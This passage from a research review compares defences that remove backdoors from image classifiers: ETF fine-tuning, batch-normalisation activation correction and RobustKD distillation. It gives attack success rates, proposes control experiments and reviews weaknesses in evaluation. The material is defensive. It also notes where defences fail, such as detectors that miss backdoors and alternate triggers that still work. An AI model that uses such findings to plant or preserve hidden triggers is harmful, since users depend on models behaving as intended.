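| ViT | BadNets | 87.1% / 95.4% | 20.5% / 96.1% | 1.2% / 92.0% |
| ViT | TrojanNN | 100% / 96.7% | 100% / 95.9% | 10.8% / 95.3% |

On ResNet-18, ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the new final layer mainly made the result more consistent across runs. With only 500 clean images, ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 22.0% against BadNets, with a standard deviation of 25.4 points over ten runs. ETF-FT left 4.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

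ETF-FT showed the clearest benefit on the vision transformer with TrojanNN, where fine-tuning had no effect, although each transformer result comes from a single run. ETF-FT did less well when the trigger was a photo filter that blurs and greys the whole image. It left an average ASR of 14.9% and reduced accuracy from 93.7% to 85.4%. Fine-tuning left an average ASR of 24.5% but reduced accuracy only to 89.8%.

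Restoring symmetry is probably not what disables the backdoor. Gu, Javidi and colleagues also applied ETF-FT to the backdoored model whose final layer had been symmetric throughout training. That layer had no distortion to correct, yet ETF-FT reduced the ASR from 90.65% to 2.56%. The method also worked on a model trained for 120 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 350, when neural collapse is weaker. The ASR fell from 94.78% to 0.86%.

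Another explanation is that the new weights point in random directions and no longer match the old features. The rest of the network then has to rearrange its features, and training on clean images pushes it to rebuild the ordinary classes but not the backdoor. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) proposes a method based on this idea that does not use symmetry. It fine-tunes the whole model and penalises the final layer's weights for staying similar to the original ones, which forces the features to shift.

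Replacing the final layer with random, asymmetric weights of the same overall size would show which explanation is right. If that worked as well as an ETF, the repair would depend on displacing the features rather than on the ETF's symmetry. Measuring NC1 before and after the repair would also show whether ETF-FT clusters each class's features more tightly. Gu, Javidi and colleagues report only accuracy and ASR for their repaired models.

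### Correcting the activations of triggered inputs

The activation-correction method leaves the trained weights unchanged and undoes the shift that a trigger causes in each neuron. It first appeared in the 2023 paper whose plots showed separate distributions for clean and triggered inputs. The journal version, *Correcting the distribution of batch normalization signals for Trojan mitigation* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), went online in November 2024.

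In the worked example from the theory section, a neuron had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on clean inputs, and a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.64 on triggered ones. Subtracting 4 from the triggered values and dividing by 0.8 makes the two distributions match. This correction raises the variance of the triggered inputs from 0.64 to 1, whereas RobustKD is designed to reduce variance.

Li and colleagues prove that such corrections work in a simplified model with two classes of Gaussian inputs, each with the same spread in every direction, and a network with one hidden layer followed by batch normalisation. In this model, α measures how much of the gap between clean and triggered activations remains, from 1 for the original network to 0 for a complete correction. The share of triggered inputs assigned to their original class rises continually as α falls. They assume that the error rate is below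 one half for each class, that the ASR is above one half, and that triggered inputs vary no more than clean inputs of the same original class.

To support the last condition, Li and colleagues remark that adding a trigger does not usually increase a class's variance. A patch typically reduces the variance because it hides part of each image, while a fixed pattern added to every image leaves it unchanged. The remark concerns variation between inputs before the network processes them, so it is compatible with a rise in within-example variance at a deep layer. But it undermines any assumption that triggered data must be more variable in general.

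In practice, the defender has to estimate the trigger, so the method first runs a detector such as Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a possible trigger and its target class. The method adds this estimated trigger to clean images, then adjusts each neuron's mean, standard deviation, and upper and lower limits until the histograms of clean and triggered activations are close. In networks with batch normalisation, it changes the stored means and standard deviations. ResNet-18 has fewer than 10,000 of these values, compared with about 11 million trainable weights.

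The defender keeps both versions of the model. When the original predicts a suspected target class, the defender runs the same input through the corrected version. If the predictions differ, the defender treats the input as triggered and uses the corrected version's prediction.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images. The last column is the share of triggered images that the repaired model assigned to their original class.

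| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Original class recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.7% | 1.4% | 91.2% | 90.3% | 88.4% |
| Clean-label | 93.0% | 5.9% | 90.6% | 89.7% | 80.6% |
| Blend | 97.3% | 12.8% | 92.6% | 89.4% | 62.5% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 99.9% | 1.6% | 92.7% | 87.2% | 33.6% |

The SIG result shows why ASR alone can be misleading. The repaired model almost never chose the target class, but it still misclassified two thirds of the triggered images. In the BadNets tests, the method also wrongly treated 13.9% of clean images from the target class as triggered.

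The method repairs only the models that its detector flags, so a backdoor that the detector misses stays in the model. Li and colleagues report that their detector caught every backdoor in the main experiments. Detectors of this type have done worse in other tests. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed almost half of the backdoored models.

These results are good evidence that feature statistics can control a backdoor, since the correction disables it without changing any trained weights. They do not isolate the effect of variance, because the method adjusts the mean, the standard deviation and the limits together. In the worked example, correcting the mean produces nearly all of the reduction in ASR. Suppose the model chooses the target class whenever the neuron exceeds 2, and the triggered values are Gaussian. The ASR is then 99.4%. Correcting only the variance lowers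 it to 97.7%, while correcting only the mean lowers it to 0.6%. Li and colleagues could test the same two partial corrections on their real networks.

### Controls for the effect of variance

Lowering raw variance cannot disable a backdoor by itself, because a ReLU network can be rescaled, as in the earlier example, so that its raw variance falls while every output stays the same. Any effect has to come from relative variance, so a test should report relative variance.

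Fu and colleagues provide a useful model for such a test, although they study output probabilities. They gave the teacher pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, and split its log-probabilities into a shared part and a difference. When they removed the difference, the students' backdoor almost disappeared. The backdoor also became much weaker when they kept the size of the difference but flipped its direction in half of the pairs, and in some students the trigger's effect was reversed. The backdoor evidently needed a consistent link between the trigger and the direction of the difference, as well as a difference in size.

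A similar control could test RobustKD. After training a mask, the researchers would shuffle its entries among the neurons of the layer. The shuffled mask changes the features by the same total amount but no longer evens them out. In network B, reordering −3, −3, 3 and 3 as 3, 3, −3 and −3 raises the first image's variance from 10 to 37 instead of lowering it to 1. If students distilled with shuffled masks also lost the backdoor, the disturbance to the features, rather than their lower variance, would explain the defence. The shuffled masks would probably harm accuracy more, so the researchers should adjust the mask strength until both groups of students are equally accurate.

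RobustKD should also be compared separately with general regularisation. Stronger penalties on large weights, random noise in the features and brief fine-tuning can all weaken a backdoor without targeting its variance. Each could be tuned to reduce accuracy by as much as RobustKD did, which was 3.7 points for the WRN 16-2 student under CKD. Only a further drop in ASR could then be attributed to the variance loss. The CROW study included this kind of comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which makes its case much stronger.

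Researchers could also test the low-variance teacher more fully by training several CKD teachers with increasing penalties, measuring the variance each one reaches, and distilling each with and without RobustKD. If variance carries the backdoor, the backdoor should transfer less under ordinary distillation as the teacher's variance falls. If variance is only a by-product, transfer should stay about the same until the penalty starts to damage the teacher.

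All of these tests should set their parameters without using the real trigger, and should measure success with other trigger patterns as well. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that after several defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance, different patterns could still activate the backdoor more than 90% of the time.

### Comparing results between papers

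The ASR that these methods leave depends heavily on the test, so it is an unreliable way to rank them. The next table shows the ASR that remained after repairing ResNet-18 models with BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10. The figures for 2,500 and 500 clean images come from Gu, Javidi and colleagues, and those for 1,000 and 100 images come from Li and colleagues. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the suspect model to match a fine-tuned copy of itself. I-BAU alternates between searching for triggers and training the model to resist them. The Neural Cleanse repair uses the trigger that its detector finds.

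| Defence | 2,500 images | 1,000 images | 500 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 2.2% | 1.9% | 10.2% | 88.8% |
| I-BAU | 5.5% | 0.9% | 32.8% | 41.8% |
| Neural Cleanse repair | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 25.3% |
| ETF-FT | 2.9% | | 4.2% | |
| Activation correction | | 1.4% | | 1.9% |

NAD appears either very effective or useless, depending on how many clean images it receives. With 1,000 images or more, all five methods bring the ASR below 6%, and the differences between them are no larger than the differences between the two papers' set-ups. Activation correction stands out only with 100 images, probably because it adjusts so few numbers. The table excludes RobustKD because it produces a new, smaller model and its paper does not include tests on CIFAR-10.

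The review of 183 defence papers by Abad, Krček and colleagues found the same difficulty across the field. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the large image dataset on which many defences fail. About 58% tested their defence against an attacker who knows how it works, as the studies of RobustKD, ETF-FT and activation correction did. Only 9 measured how well the attacks are hidden in the images, features or weights.

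Abad, Krček and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments using each defence's default settings. NAD was among the best defences on CIFAR-100, leaving an ASR of around 25% on convolutional networks, but it severely reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how much of a backdoor remains. This is a particular concern for ETF-FT's transformer results.

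Their advice includes reporting the spread over repeated runs, testing each defence on clean models, and tuning every method in a comparison equally. The last point applies to all three repairs. Li and colleagues tuned the competing methods for their best results, whereas Gu, Javidi and colleagues kept the default settings on ResNet-18 and tuned every method lightly on the transformer. RobustKD's algorithm uses the ASR, but the ordinary distillation it is compared with does not.
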